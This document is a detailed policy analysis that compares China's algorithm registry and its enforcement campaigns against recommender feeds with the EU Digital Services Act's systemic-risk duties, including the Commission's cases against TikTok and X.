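The questions about the algorithm itself are shorter than headlines suggested. According to Pekingnology, the 2022 manual has companies describe the algorithm in up to 200 characters, choose its uses from a menu, and state whether its inputs include biometric or identity data. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, read the manual as requiring the name and source of every dataset used in training, but Pekingnology noticed that this part was optional. The manual's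 screenshots omit two further pages, one on the algorithm's "strategy" and one on its risks and how the company prevents them. If companies tell the CAC what their recommenders maximize, they probably do so on those pages or in the self-assessment report.

Companies write that report on a template that varies with the type of algorithm. Every template covers risk mitigation and users' rights, and Pi and colleagues list what else each one requires:

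| Type of algorithm | Further subjects of the self-assessment |
|---|---|
| Personalized recommendation, ranking, information retrieval | Content governance, diversity |
| Content filtering | Content governance |
| Dispatching of workers and orders | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative AI offered to users | Content governance, model security, data security |
| Generative AI supplied to other companies | Model security, data security |

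Under "content governance", the subject of the 2019 rules, a video app's report presumably explains how the app promotes mainstream values. The report must also cover diversity, which Article 12 only encourages.

### What everyone else can read

Article 29 obliges officials to keep any commercial secrets they learn during assessments and inspections confidential. The public gets a short text that the company has written for publication. In the first batch, this was usually a single page with six brief answers. Weibo's entry for its hot-search list, as Sheehan and Du summarize it, amounts to this:

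**hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient**

Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about Weibo's algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula. It adds a topic's scores for searches, discussion and dissemination, then multiplies the sum by a coefficient. Suppose one topic scores 60, 20 and 20, for a sum of 100, and another scores 20, 30 and 40, for a sum of 90. The first topic leads if the coefficients are equal, but the second leads with 108 if its coefficient is 1.2 and the first topic's is 1. The formula does not show how Weibo calculates the coefficient or over what period it counts searches, so a reader cannot predict which topic will lead. It also has no term for the "positive energy" topics that Weibo added to the list in 2018, or for the manual intervention that Article 11 requires.

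Douyin's entry, which Pekingnology translated, is longer and better. It lists the behaviour the model learns from, including viewing time, likes and dislikes, and explains that the system estimates the probability of an interaction, then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention, and other mechanisms". To keep users out of information cocoons, Douyin mixes in some categories they seldom watch and one random item each time. Some of what the company presented on its transparency website in 2025 was therefore already public. But the entry gives no weights, no figure for the share of unfamiliar material, and no account of who intervenes or why.

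Entries used to be hard to find because the CAC released them in batches as Word files, which researchers had to download and combine. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the old filing site with a single system for algorithms, generative AI, synthetic media and blockchain services. Visitors can search it by company, filing name or number, as IT Home (2026) reported in *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线*. In its notice, the CAC promises easier searching but does not mention longer entries.

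The British register, by contrast, covers the government's own algorithms. Since February 2024, central departments have had to publish a detailed record of each tool that affects or deals with the public, including its data, its risks and the role of human reviewers. But no regulator checks the records, and a department that leaves one out faces no penalty. Pi and colleagues give the example of a police tool for predicting domestic abuse. In its record, the police listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had added no assessment, and only other sources revealed that they had put the tool on hold. British citizens can read far more about the algorithms in their register than Chinese citizens can in theirs, but the British register does not cover private platforms' feeds. The EU's DSA covers those feeds through audits and data access for researchers.

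### Who has filed

Pi and colleagues combined the published Chinese batches and counted the entries by date, type and company. By November 2025 there were 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. Generative AI services made up 67.3 percent and technical support for generative AI another 20.0 percent. The remaining eighth or so, roughly 740 entries, covered every other type, from video feeds and search engines to courier dispatch. China created the registry for recommenders, but it now consists mostly of generative AI. Generative AI also has a separate filing track for models, which had 1,245 services on it by the end of October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

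About three quarters of the entities have filed a single algorithm. Tencent has the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. These counts are a poor measure of influence, because the main feed of a video app and a start-up's image generator each count as one entry. Local subsidies for registered algorithms may also have raised the total. The entries are more useful for tracking the industry. The AI company DeepSeek, for instance, appeared in the registry in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Pi and colleagues argue that even thin entries become informative in bulk. This is true for learning who is building what, but not for learning what any one feed maximizes.

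### Can a filing set or verify an objective?

Article 24 does not require a company to file its objective or its weights. The company describes the algorithm in its own words, and the description can be true without giving enough detail to determine the ranking. In the earlier example of four clips, the app could file the sentence "we rank clips by the predicted chance that a user will finish or share them". That sentence is accurate whether sharing has a weight of 2, which puts the outrage clip first, or 0.5, which puts the gossip clip first. Because companies need to report only changes to the information they have filed, an app that never filed its weights could change them without reporting it.

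Verification would require more than a description. Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that the registry gave the state access to companies' code, which some observers had assumed it did, and further reporting supported their reading. But in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, a Chinese article on governing algorithms without opening them, Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024) write that platforms submit a complete set of code. Yan works for the internet regulator of Shanxi province, so the statement deserves some weight. Still, none of the fields that Pekingnology lists is for code. Officials may instead obtain it during assessments, when Article 28 requires companies to provide technical and data support.

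Zhang Nan and colleagues doubt that officials could confirm a recommender's effects even by reading its code. Platforms revise their systems constantly, so a filing soon goes out of date. The effects also depend on a huge population of real users, which the state does not have. X's published code, for example, shows the weights, but the system's predictions come from a model trained on people's behaviour.

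Officials may also struggle to assess the information they already receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language. Three years later, Pi and colleagues still think it uncertain whether the authorities can verify such detailed submissions.

Sheehan and Du still warn against dismissing the registry. They argue that officials previously did not know what information they lacked, and that a rough outline of the important algorithms shows them where to ask for more. Early attempts to control the Chinese internet also looked clumsy until the state had learned enough about the industry to tighten them. Later events partly support this view. The CAC extended filing to synthetic media and then to generative AI, and in 2025 it added requirements on labelling AI-generated content. In January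 2026 the authorities issued a trial "negative list" of bad algorithmic practices in food delivery, ride-hailing, online shopping and similar services, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). The list is much more specific than anything in Article 20, but Xinhua does not connect it with the registry, and public complaints about couriers' working conditions could have prompted it without any filings. The state has clearly learned to demand more information, but there is much less evidence that it has learned to check a feed's objective.

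### Testing the feed from outside

Zhang Nan and colleagues propose measuring what the recommender shows instead of relying on the description. They tried this on four of China's most popular apps, two for news and two for short videos, which they identify only by letters. They used seven new phone numbers to open seven accounts on each app. They assigned five of the accounts one subject each (odd news, celebrities, food, military affairs or history), and liked, saved or commented only on items about that subject. With the other two, the controls, they looked at every item without reacting. They logged in to each account ten times between 21 and 26 February 2022 and viewed the first 30 items each time, for a total of 8,400 items.

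Three of the apps soon began showing items that matched each account's interest. On news app J, the military account's feed had 3 military items out of 30 at the first login and 29 at the ninth. Over the last three logins, the chosen subject filled about 91 percent of the feed for the food and military accounts, but only 57 percent for the celebrity account. For accounts with a fairly narrow interest, Zhang Nan and colleagues report shares of more than 90 percent on video app D and around 60 percent on video app K. The second news app, T, hardly adjusted its feed to the account and seemed to tailor it to the phone instead, so different accounts on the same device got much the same items.

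App J also seemed to favour odd news. The celebrity account received 168 items on other subjects, and 96 of them were odd news, although the account had never reacted to any. Zhang Nan and colleagues conclude that the platform had set its algorithm to favour such material. That is possible, but a system that maximizes engagement would do the same if most new users click on odd news. Tests of this kind show only what a feed contains, but different objectives can produce the same feed. The experiment shows that outsiders can measure differences between recommenders, but with one account for each interest and less than a week of data, it cannot show how large those differences are for ordinary users. It also ended just before the Provisions took effect, so it cannot measure their impact.

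An inspector could check compliance with a duty like the one in Article 11 without knowing the formula, by opening a few thousand accounts and counting how much approved material appears on the first screen. Zhang Nan and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which telecom operators would supply the regulator with a large stock of virtual phone numbers for opening accounts. The regulator would use these accounts to check whether opt-outs work, what teenagers see in youth mode, and whether a user with extreme tastes ends up with illegal content. They also want officials to use the results to identify contentious topics and, where necessary, change how platforms recommend them, to block extreme ideas, "erroneous" currents of thought and false information.

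## How China enforces its instructions and what appears on screen

Enforcement can reward a different objective from the one a law states. The Provisions do not rank the many duties they give companies, so a company deciding what to change first has to look at what officials inspect and punish. The duty to promote mainstream values (Articles 6 and 11) formally counts no more than the duty to protect couriers (Article 20), but managers who see officials reprimand a competitor over its trending list will probably fix their own list first. Published cases are the best available evidence of the objective that the state enforces, though they are an imperfect guide because the CAC chooses which ones to announce and can also deal with companies in private.

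### The campaign of 2024–25

Chinese regulators often enforce internet rules through campaigns that focus on a short list of problems for a few months. A 2022 campaign emphasized inspections of large platforms with a strong influence on public opinion, according to the order translated in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action*. On 24 November 2024, the CAC, the ministries for industry and public security, and the market regulator announced another campaign. The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* reports that companies had until 31 December to examine and correct their own algorithms, and that officials would verify the results in January and finish assessing them by 14 February 2025.

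Most of the targets were things users complain about. According to *Campaign launched to tackle issue of algorithms* (Jiang Chenglong, 2024), platforms had to stop pushing highly similar content, stop forcing users to pick interest tags, and offer a "not interested" button. They also had to publish the principles behind their trending lists and detect the fake accounts that manipulate them. Delivery companies could no longer cut delivery times so far that riders broke traffic rules to keep up. Shops could not charge people different prices based on their age, occupation or spending.

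Companies also had a checklist to work through, which Cai Ming examines for the law firm Guantao in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. The checklist turns some vague duties into records that an inspector can ask for. For a trending list, the platform must log the time, each topic's rank and the data behind its popularity score, which would let officials reconstruct why a topic rose. For a personal feed, the platform must have measures against repetitive recommendations, such as removing duplicates and scattering similar items, whereas Article 12 of the Provisions only encourages such measures. But the items Cai lists set no minimum for how varied a feed must be, and it is much easier for an official to confirm that a platform has these measures than to tell whether they work.

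On 22 May 2025 the CAC announced changes that platforms had made, as Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down on Info Bubbles*. Douyin now let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app known in English as RedNote, had a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili had also changed features. The CAC admitted that some features were ineffective, that recommended content was low in quality and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. It promised regular inspections.

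Douyin had its own reasons to cooperate. At a forum in March 2025, its president, Han Shangyou, said that users quickly tire of a feed with only one kind of content. Huanqiu reports him saying that Douyin had therefore made variety a goal and built a model with more than 100 objectives. The variety that a regulator asks for may keep people watching anyway, so Douyin's cooperation is weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand that reduced its audience.

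### Do information cocoons exist?

The campaign's premise was that recommenders confine people to "information cocoons", but researchers disagree about whether they do. Public concern has some basis. Lim (2024), in *Beijing's internet censors have a new target*, recalls the June 2024 attack on a Japanese mother and child in Suzhou, in which a Chinese woman died trying to protect them. Critics said nationalist rhetoric on Chinese platforms was to blame, and Tencent and NetEase later cracked down on anti-Japanese content. The case suggests that hostile material circulated widely, but not that recommenders had cut its audience off from other content.

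In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer direct evidence of narrowing. They collected 1,719 samples by recording two people using short-video apps, then trained models to imitate how each person watched. They ran these simulated users on new Bilibili accounts and counted the different categories in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 videos, the count had fallen by 20 percent for one simulated user and 40 percent for the other.

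To test whether users can escape, Zhao and colleagues had each simulated user watch 400 videos in character and 400 with its habits reversed, lingering where it would normally have swiped away. They scored the change in the mix of categories from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap):

| Platform | Simulated user A | Simulated user B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |
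| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |

On Douyin, user B's feed barely reacted to the reversal. But two users are too few to rank the platforms, and the imitation was rough. The model's predictions of user A's viewing times were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, compared with an average real viewing time of only 7.8 seconds per video.

Other research suggests, by contrast, that algorithms can broaden what people see. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a large experiment on WeChat, compared the influence of algorithms and friends, and concluded that algorithms help people engage with material unlike what they have read before. *News Diversity Under Algorithms* (2025) used automated test accounts on Douyin and found that personalized news covered more categories than it would by chance. The algorithm contributed more to this variety than users' own choices did.

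These findings can all be true because the studies use different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues compare a feed with its own first days, when the platform has no data on the user and shows a bit of everything, so almost any personalization will look like narrowing. The WeChat experiment compares the algorithm with friends, who tend to share the user's interests. Counting categories also misses differences of opinion. A feed with items on floods, football, trade and the army covers four subjects even if every item comes from state media. A platform can therefore satisfy a demand for this kind of variety without showing anyone a dissenting view.

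### The trending-list penalties of September 2025

In September 2025 the CAC punished five platforms over their trending lists, which officials can check by opening the apps. Caixin's *China's Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) gives the dates.

| Platform | Penalty announced | What officials faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | 11 September | Celebrity news and trivial topics |
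| Weibo | 20 September | Celebrity gossip and trivial topics |
| Kuaishou | 20 September | Celebrity gossip and trivial topics |
| Toutiao | 23 September | "Harmful information" on the main list, with related topics pinned to the top of pages |
| UC Browser (Alibaba) | 23 September | Extreme and sensitive incidents, including cyberbullying and the private affairs of minors |

The platforms received similar orders. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that Beijing's internet regulator, under the CAC's guidance, warned Weibo and Kuaishou, set a deadline for corrections and held those responsible to account. *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025) reports that Toutiao's managers were summoned, given a deadline and ordered to discipline the staff involved. The CAC announced "strict punishment"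 for responsible individuals in the Xiaohongshu case, but Space Daily noted that the agency gave no details. None of these reports mentions a fine.

The companies accepted the criticism at once. Weibo set up a task force and promised to upgrade its algorithms, improve its complaint channels and highlight topics of public value instead of celebrity trivia. Kuaishou promised tighter content governance and more diverse trending topics. Xiaohongshu said it would learn from the episode.

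Officials did not need the Provisions for these cases. Luo and Li say the campaign's legal foundation was the content rules in force since March 2020, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued preliminary findings following investigation into Xiaohongshu platform* cites the same rules. All five complaints were about material that should not have been on the list, and none accused a company of showing too little mainstream content. Still, punishing a company for showing one kind of content can lead it to promote another, as Weibo's promise to highlight topics of public value shows.

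The UC Browser case involved more serious matters than gossip, including cyberbullying and the exposure of children's private lives, which are harmful and also worry regulators elsewhere. According to Caixin's summary, the list also featured "extreme and sensitive negative incidents" from non-authoritative sources. A true report of a crime or a disaster could fit that description, and the mention of sources suggests officials would object less to the same story from an official outlet. On 22 September, the day before the announcement, the CAC had started a campaign against content that provokes negative emotions and conflict between groups.

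The cases suggest that a platform's surest way to avoid public punishment is to keep gossip and alarming incidents off the lists that everyone can see. This objective is narrower than the one in Article 11 and much easier to enforce, because regulators need many accounts to inspect personal feeds.

Senior officials describe the purpose in openly political terms. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, wrote about it in the Party journal *Qiushi* on 1 December 2026. In Cowhig's translation (2026), *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, Zhuang quotes Xi's warning that a Party that fails the test of the internet will not stay in power over the long term. Zhuang also reports that more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts.

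### Enforcement for workers, shoppers and companies

The CAC also uses campaigns to protect people from the platforms. In May 2026 it reported the results of the trial "negative list" issued in January. According to Xinhua, companies including Meituan, JD.com, Didi and Taobao's instant shopping service had introduced 63 measures. Several platforms pledged not to assign orders according to a worker's age, gender or previous orders. Delivery platforms allowed more flexible delivery times and largely stopped fining riders for lateness. The platforms also promised not to charge people more for the same purchase because of their browsing history or willingness to pay.

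The negative list was not the only reason for these changes. Meituan had already said in 2025 that it would phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of that year, Huanqiu reported. At the forum in March 2025, the company announced that riders would get a reminder after eight hours of work in a day and that the app would log them out after twelve. These promises followed the 2024–25 campaign and years of public anger about riders' conditions. The results that Xinhua lists are mostly pledges and new features, with no figures on accidents or earnings.

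The CAC complained that some platforms fixed only selected problems and that others would not act until their competitors did. Waiting is understandable, because a delivery company that gives its riders more time may lose customers to a faster competitor. A rule that binds every company removes that risk, so the state can get companies to make a change that none would want to make alone. This part of the enforcement record serves people who have little power over the algorithm, and it is hard to describe as propaganda or censorship.

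Companies also benefit from enforcement. In 2026 the CAC launched a two-month campaign against "malicious hyping" of information about businesses, titled "Optimizing the Online Business Environment" in Sinocism's translation. Business leaders had been asking for such protection. Lim reports that in November 2024 Zhong Shanshan, head of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring, demanded an apology from ByteDance's founder for failing to suppress a smear campaign. Whether the CAC's campaign protects companies from lies or from fair criticism depends on what officials count as malicious.

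### What platforms say they promote

None of the September penalties was for promoting too little, but companies are keen to tell officials how much they promote. A CAC department organized the March 2025 forum, whose theme was mainstream values. Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said there that media organizations had supplied 96 percent of the trending topics on social and current affairs in 2024, Huanqiu reports. In the second half of that year, the number of media-hosted topics in the top ten rose by 90 percent over the previous period. Wang said Weibo had been helping more "positive energy" topics onto the trending list and giving them extra traffic.

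Weibo also lets media organizations label their own posts, for instance as an "official response" or "thematic publicity", and uses these labels to give their original posts more weight in recommendations. This bonus is similar to the one added to the firefighter clip in the earlier example. The outlets, rather than Weibo, decide which posts qualify. Huanqiu does not report how large the bonus is.

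Sixth Tone reports that for 2025 Kuaishou pledged traffic worth 100 billion yuan ($13.6 billion), plus 1 billion yuan in cash, to a "positive algorithm" initiative for trustworthy and high-quality material. Nearly all of the pledge is traffic, which Kuaishou presumably prices itself, so the sum cannot be converted into a share of the feed. Executives also have reason to exaggerate in front of their regulator. Weibo's record did not protect it from a penalty for celebrity gossip less than six months after Wang's speech.

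### Government accounts on Douyin

Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, recorded the topics on one of these lists, Douyin's trending page, every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020. They later collected 50,813 videos on those topics. Of the videos not about Covid-19, 42.5 percent came from accounts affiliated with the government, the Party or official media. Ordinary users supplied 30.8 percent, celebrities 14.7 percent and non-official media 12.0 percent.

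Official media posted the largest share of that 42.5 percent. By the paper's averages for each type of account, television stations, radio stations and other official media outside the newspapers posted almost 60 percent of the affiliated videos, while government and Party bodies posted only about 13 percent. Much of the material was not political. Only 33.7 percent was propaganda, even under a broad definition that included traffic notices from the authorities. Another 30.0 percent was human-interest stories, 10.4 percent was entertainment, and 8.1 percent was "positive energy" stories that did not mention the state, such as one about a delivery man who saved six people.

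Some topics appeared at officials' request or in cooperation with them. In 2018, for example, Douyin and the Ministry of Public Security promoted a topic that saluted the police and army as heroes. To better identify the topics officials wanted on the list, Lu and Pan looked at those that only affiliated accounts had covered. Propaganda still made up less than half of these topics, reaching 49.8 percent for government and Party accounts. This measure is indirect, because official accounts may be the only ones to cover a topic, such as the appointment of an acting mayor, that interests nobody else.

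In *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found 18,684 accounts that had posted 5.14 million videos between June 2020 and June 2021. Police and other security bodies ran almost a third of the accounts, more than state media did. Human coders watched a sample of 18,571 videos and classed nearly 49 percent of the content as propaganda.

The later study defines propaganda differently from the 2022 paper, so that figure does not show that propaganda had increased. The later study includes stories about good deeds, which it labels "moral society", because they suggest that the regime has produced a good society. It leaves out government announcements, which the 2022 paper counted.

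In June 2020, entertainment and sensational material made up 86.2 percent of the trending videos from accounts without government ties. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a Stanford summary of the study, puts the share at 25 percent for government-affiliated accounts, which devoted 21 percent of their videos to moral society, 11 percent to nationalism and 8 percent to the Party line.

Lu and colleagues argue that promotion by algorithm cannot hold an audience on its own, because if a platform shows everyone the same official video, many people will swipe past it or spend less time on the app. They say the state copes by having thousands of local offices make videos for different tastes, with central accounts reposting the best ones. Among central videos that had a local match, 55 percent had appeared on a local account first. Central accounts got more likes, comments and reshares for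 videos that came from local accounts than for their own. The borrowed videos contained more propaganda than the central accounts' own videos, so borrowing entertainment does not explain the difference. But central accounts probably pick local videos that are already doing well, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of local production.

One of the local videos shows a firefighter in raging floodwater, with shaky footage and heroic music. In the earlier example, the firefighter clip needed a bonus above 0.45 to reach first place. A more gripping clip, with an engagement score of 0.80, would need just over 0.10. So when propaganda is more engaging, a platform that must promote it gives up less engagement, and users are less likely to notice the promotion.

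Neither study can show what the Provisions changed, because both datasets predate March 2022. Both also begin after the 2019 content rules had taken effect, so they offer no clean baseline. The trending page is also separate from the personal feed. Douyin opens on recommended videos, and users had to tap the search button to find the trending list. The 2025 study mainly counts what accounts posted, which may differ greatly from what people watched. Neither study separates a ranking boost from ordinary popularity. A rescue video can reach the trending page because an official asked for it, because Douyin's formula favours verified accounts, or because people like rescues.

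In a later test that comes closer to personal feeds, Shi Wen and Lu Jiayan (2025) ran simulated users on a leading Chinese short-video platform to find out which news reaches people with different interests. Authoritative or local news reached a wider range of users and appeared alongside personalized items. This could happen because the platform boosts official news, or because most people want to know about a local flood and trust the official account of it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could post the same rescue clip from a fire brigade's account and from a bystander's, with similar followings, and compare how many people the platform shows each one to before anyone has reacted.

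## The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to assess what harm their services may do in the EU and then reduce it. TikTok, for example, has to find out whether the videos it shows are hurting anyone. The act has no list of encouraged content and no counterpart to "positive energy", so it does not require TikTok to find videos that deserve more exposure, as China's rules require of Douyin.

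The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it. National regulators and the Commission cooperate through the European Board for Digital Services, which publishes a yearly survey of the risks. Its second survey, dated 1 July 2026, drew on the risk reports of 23 platforms and two search engines (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

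### Four categories of risk

Article 34 requires each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four categories, shown here with invented examples.

| Category in Article 34 | How a recommender could contribute |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | A shopping app recommends a toy that breaks safety law |
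| Fundamental rights, including free expression, media pluralism, privacy, non-discrimination and the rights of the child | A feed gives posts in a minority language less reach |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | A large weight on replies spreads angry rumours during a campaign |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | A feed shows a 14-year-old one dieting video after another |

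For every category of risk, the company must consider how its recommender's design affects that risk. The law therefore covers the ranking formula, though it doesn't mention likes, shares or weights. In its survey, the Board goes a little further and treats the usual objective, maximizing engagement and time spent, as a risk factor. It warns that recommenders built for this purpose may lead to compulsive use and may amplify content that is bad for minors' mental health. But the Board also says that nothing in the survey is guidance on how to comply.

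The categories can conflict. Moving an outrage clip down the feed may improve civic discourse, but it also reduces the reach of lawful speech, and the second category includes the right to free expression. Article 34 does not rank the categories.

### Mitigation, audits, data and fines

Under Article 35, companies must respond to systemic risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and must pay particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. The article lists measures a company may choose from, including testing and adapting its recommender, but does not specify how large any change must be. If a company chose a ranking penalty too small to change the order of the feed, however, the Commission would have grounds to object that the measure was not "effective".

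Under Article 37, an outside audit firm checks once a year whether the platform has met its duties. The platform pays the firm, which raises a question about the firm's independence. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must recommend improvements unless the opinion is wholly positive. The platform then has a month to adopt them or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must also publish its risk assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

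Article 40 lets the Commission and the national regulator demand data and an explanation of a recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing. Officially vetted academic researchers can request internal data to study systemic risk. They could, for example, ask TikTok for the sequences of videos it showed to a sample of teenage accounts. The published rules for China's registry give researchers no comparable right.

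The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. Six percent of that is about $11 billion, while the largest fine in China's Provisions is about $14,000.

### Following one risk through TikTok

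Compulsive and repetitive viewing by teenagers is the risk that has advanced furthest in this process. Isola (2026) traces it through TikTok's risk report for 2025 in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

TikTok acknowledges in the report that recommendations matched to a user's interests may narrow what the user sees, and that repeatedly watching the same kind of video may harm well-being even when each video complies with the rules. It calls such material "Concentrated Content" and groups it with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges under the broad heading "Online Engagement Risks". TikTok rates only the group as a whole: severity medium-high, probability likely, and overall risk medium-high before mitigation and medium after it. It gives no separate rating for repetitive viewing by 13-to-17-year-olds. Isola also found little information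 about what users see after a first video on a sensitive theme.

TikTok's main mitigation measure is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid showing a run of similar videos on themes that may become a problem through repetition. This appears to be the same kind of technique as the scattering of similar items that Article 12 of China's Provisions encourages. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. Its description would fit a model that allows one video about sadness in every five, or one in every twenty. A teenager who watches 200 videos in an evening could see 40 such videos under the first setting and 10 under the second.

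The evidence that the remedy works is also weak. TikTok supports its "medium" rating with figures on the removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people adopted the tools it offers users, but not what effect the tools had.

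An auditor must judge whether these measures effectively reduce the risk, but neither Article 35 nor TikTok's report provides a numerical benchmark. The auditor can confirm that TikTok runs dispersion models, much as a Chinese inspector can confirm that a platform has measures against repetitive recommendations. To judge the models' effect, the auditor would need to see the sequences of videos that users actually received and decide how many sad videos are too many.

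The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender, and said these could together put people into "autopilot mode". It also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to Stokel-Walker.

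A preliminary finding on the protection of minors followed in July, and another, on 6 November 2026, covered the For You feed. The European Commission explains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that it is concerned that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately (Article 34) nor took effective measures against it (Article 35). Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the finding closely echoes two Amnesty International studies, which documented how the feed could draw children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

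Officials told reporters that the EU had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and that, to their knowledge, nobody else in the world had either (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). One official described the case as "addressing a business model". The worldwide claim is doubtful because Chinese regulators disciplined ByteDance's Toutiao over its click-driven feed in 2017 and 2018, although they wanted something very different in its place.

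Preliminary findings are formal accusations that TikTok can answer after inspecting the evidence. The Commission can then drop the case, accept binding commitments or issue a decision with a fine. In December 2025 TikTok ended a dispute about its advertising archive by making commitments. Both cases about its feed were still at the preliminary stage in November 2026.

### Fines and open cases

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, fining X €120 million on three grounds, none of which concerned ranking (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). X sold "verified" blue checkmarks without meaningful identity checks, which the Commission treated as deceptive design (Article 25). Its advertising archive lacked required information (Article 39), and it did not give researchers effective access to public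 data (Article 40(12)). The Commission left its other inquiries into X open, including the one into X's recommender system.

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists further cases that concern minors. These cases and those in Pingen and Isola show how far the Commission has got in enforcing the risk duties.

| Company | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
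| X | Recommender | Proceedings since December 2023, extended on 26 January 2026 |
| X | Risks from the AI tool Grok (Articles 34, 35 and 42) | Proceedings opened on 26 January 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design (Articles 34 and 35) | Preliminary finding, 6 February 2026 |
| Shein | Illegal products, addictive rewards, recommender transparency | Proceedings opened on 17 February 2026 |
| Meta | Children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding, April 2026 |
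| Temu | Risk of illegal products (Article 34) | Fine, May 2026 |
| TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Repetitive harmful recommendations (Articles 34 and 35) | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 |

In November, officials said the TikTok case was their first direct challenge to engagement-based ranking. If they were right, they had by then investigated X's recommender for almost three years without making a finding against this kind of ranking. X published its recommender's weights in August 2026, during the investigation, but a weight alone does not prove that the feed harmed civic discourse.

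The Temu case suggests why the duty is easier to enforce for some risks than for others. In July 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform had not properly assessed the risk of illegal goods. It had used test shoppers, who were very likely to come across baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules. Temu's own assessment had relied on general industry information instead of data from its marketplace. Product-safety law already defines an unsafe toy, so the Commission could compare Temu's assessment with what its shoppers found. The Commission has no similar legal definition for judging how many sad videos are unhealthy or how much political anger is acceptable.

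### Is a duty about risk neutral about values?

The claim that the DSA is neutral has a sound basis. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the law regulates the procedures, safeguards and risk-management systems that platforms use, and does not directly regulate content. For example, no article in the DSA lets the Commission order more coverage of a speech by its president.

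Husovec (2024) argues in *The Digital Services Act's red line* that the Commission may regulate a platform's design and processes but may not use the risk duties to suppress lawful opinions or lawful but false statements. He is responding to critics who fear that vague wording will turn the Commission into a "Ministry of Truth" for disinformation. Husovec accepts that officials could abuse the law but denies that such abuse is built into it.

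An instruction to reduce the weight of shares for every post concerns design, while an instruction to lower the score of posts that criticize EU migration policy concerns viewpoint. The Commission could not lawfully give the second instruction. The TikTok finding falls in between because it favors no viewpoint but depends on subject matter. The Commission complained about repeated videos on sadness and body image, and would presumably have been less concerned about repeated videos on chess. To comply, TikTok needs a classifier that recognizes sadness, which may also catch a video by someone who recovered from depression and explains where to find help.

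The line also limits what the Commission may order more than it limits the effects of those orders. As the example of four clips showed, lowering the weight on shares can demote outrage just as a direct penalty does, so a rule about design can make one kind of speech less visible without naming it. The design rule is still safer for free expression because it applies to the Commission's supporters and opponents alike. But if one party's supporters share posts far more than another's, the rule will reduce that party's reach more.

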